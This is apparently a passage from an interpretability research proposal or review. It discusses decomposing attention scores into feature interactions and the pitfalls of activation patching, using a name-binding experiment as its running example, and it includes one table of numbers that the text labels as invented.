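The fixed attention is the greater difficulty for this experiment. A graph can show that the 5 influenced the answer, but not why the model attended to the 5 instead of the 12, which is the question about binding. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" by repeating "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still lists the problem as a limitation of the method.

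Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed part of it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attention head as determining where to look and what to pass on. Where it looks depends on a score for each earlier position. Kamath and colleagues split that score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. They also calculated how much each head contributes to each link in the graph.

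For the question about Ben, the scores might break down as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Features in the question and at the number | Score for 5 | Score for 12 |
|---|---|---|
| "Ben" and "belongs to Ben" | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| "second person" and "second in the list" | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "needs a number" and "number" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 2.5 |

If the name match score fell from 3.0 to 0.5 for Teblun, the 5's lead would shrink from 4.0 to 1.5. The lower match score would be direct evidence that an unfamiliar name weakens the match, and it would distinguish this problem from weak position tracking.

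In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what the heads could match, the model produced generic aunt names instead of Sally. They have not applied the method to binding, which they list as future work. The method explains each position's score separately, but attention depends on how the scores compare, so researchers still have to search by hand for reasons why a head did not attend to the 12.

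Other work tries to make the matches easier to read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which heads compare positions into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains a model to attend to fewer positions. In GPT-2, this reduced the number of heads needed to account for 90 percent of an effect by a factor of 3.4. But the retrained model might handle unfamiliar names differently from the original.

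### Known pitfalls of patching

Models often have more than one way to compute an answer, so repairing or disabling one may change little. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10 percent of the attention heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they held the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed, they had to alter fewer than half as many, apparently because other heads had been compensating.

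Xu found a related problem when testing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". In Pythia 1B, disabling heads that attend to Mary raised accuracy by 7 points, and disabling heads that attend to John lowered it by 33. Disabling both sets lowered it by 53, so the heads that attend to Mary did help when the other set was disabled. If patching Teblun's name at one layer fails to help, researchers should try several layers together before concluding that the name is harmless.

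The experiment should record the model's scores for 16, 30 and 28 as well as its final answers, because accuracy alone can miss an effect. In OLMoE 1B-7B, disabling the heads that attend to John left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced Mary's lead in the model's scores from 3.95 to 0.95.

Patching could also create activations that never occur in normal use. Han and colleagues set the outputs of whole components to zero and acknowledge that this may not reflect how the model naturally works. Xu replaced each head's output with its average, which is usually a milder change. A patch that combines one fragment of "Teblun" with part of "Ben" could be just as unnatural, and the model might fail because the combination is strange. Applying the same patch to stories the model already solves would show how much damage the patch itself does.

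Xu's binding test in Pythia showed that attention heads can attend to the right place without helping. Leaving out the heads that attended mainly to the first token of the text produced a set that did support binding, and disabling that set lowered the score by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo 1B because it excluded the heads that supported binding. When Xu tested OLMo's five candidate heads one at a time, three helped, one interfered and one made no difference.

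A head may also change its behaviour from one text to another. Haklay and colleagues checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous token. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42 percent of the time. A head that reliably finds Ben's number might do something else when the name is Teblun, so researchers would have to identify the important heads separately for each type of name.
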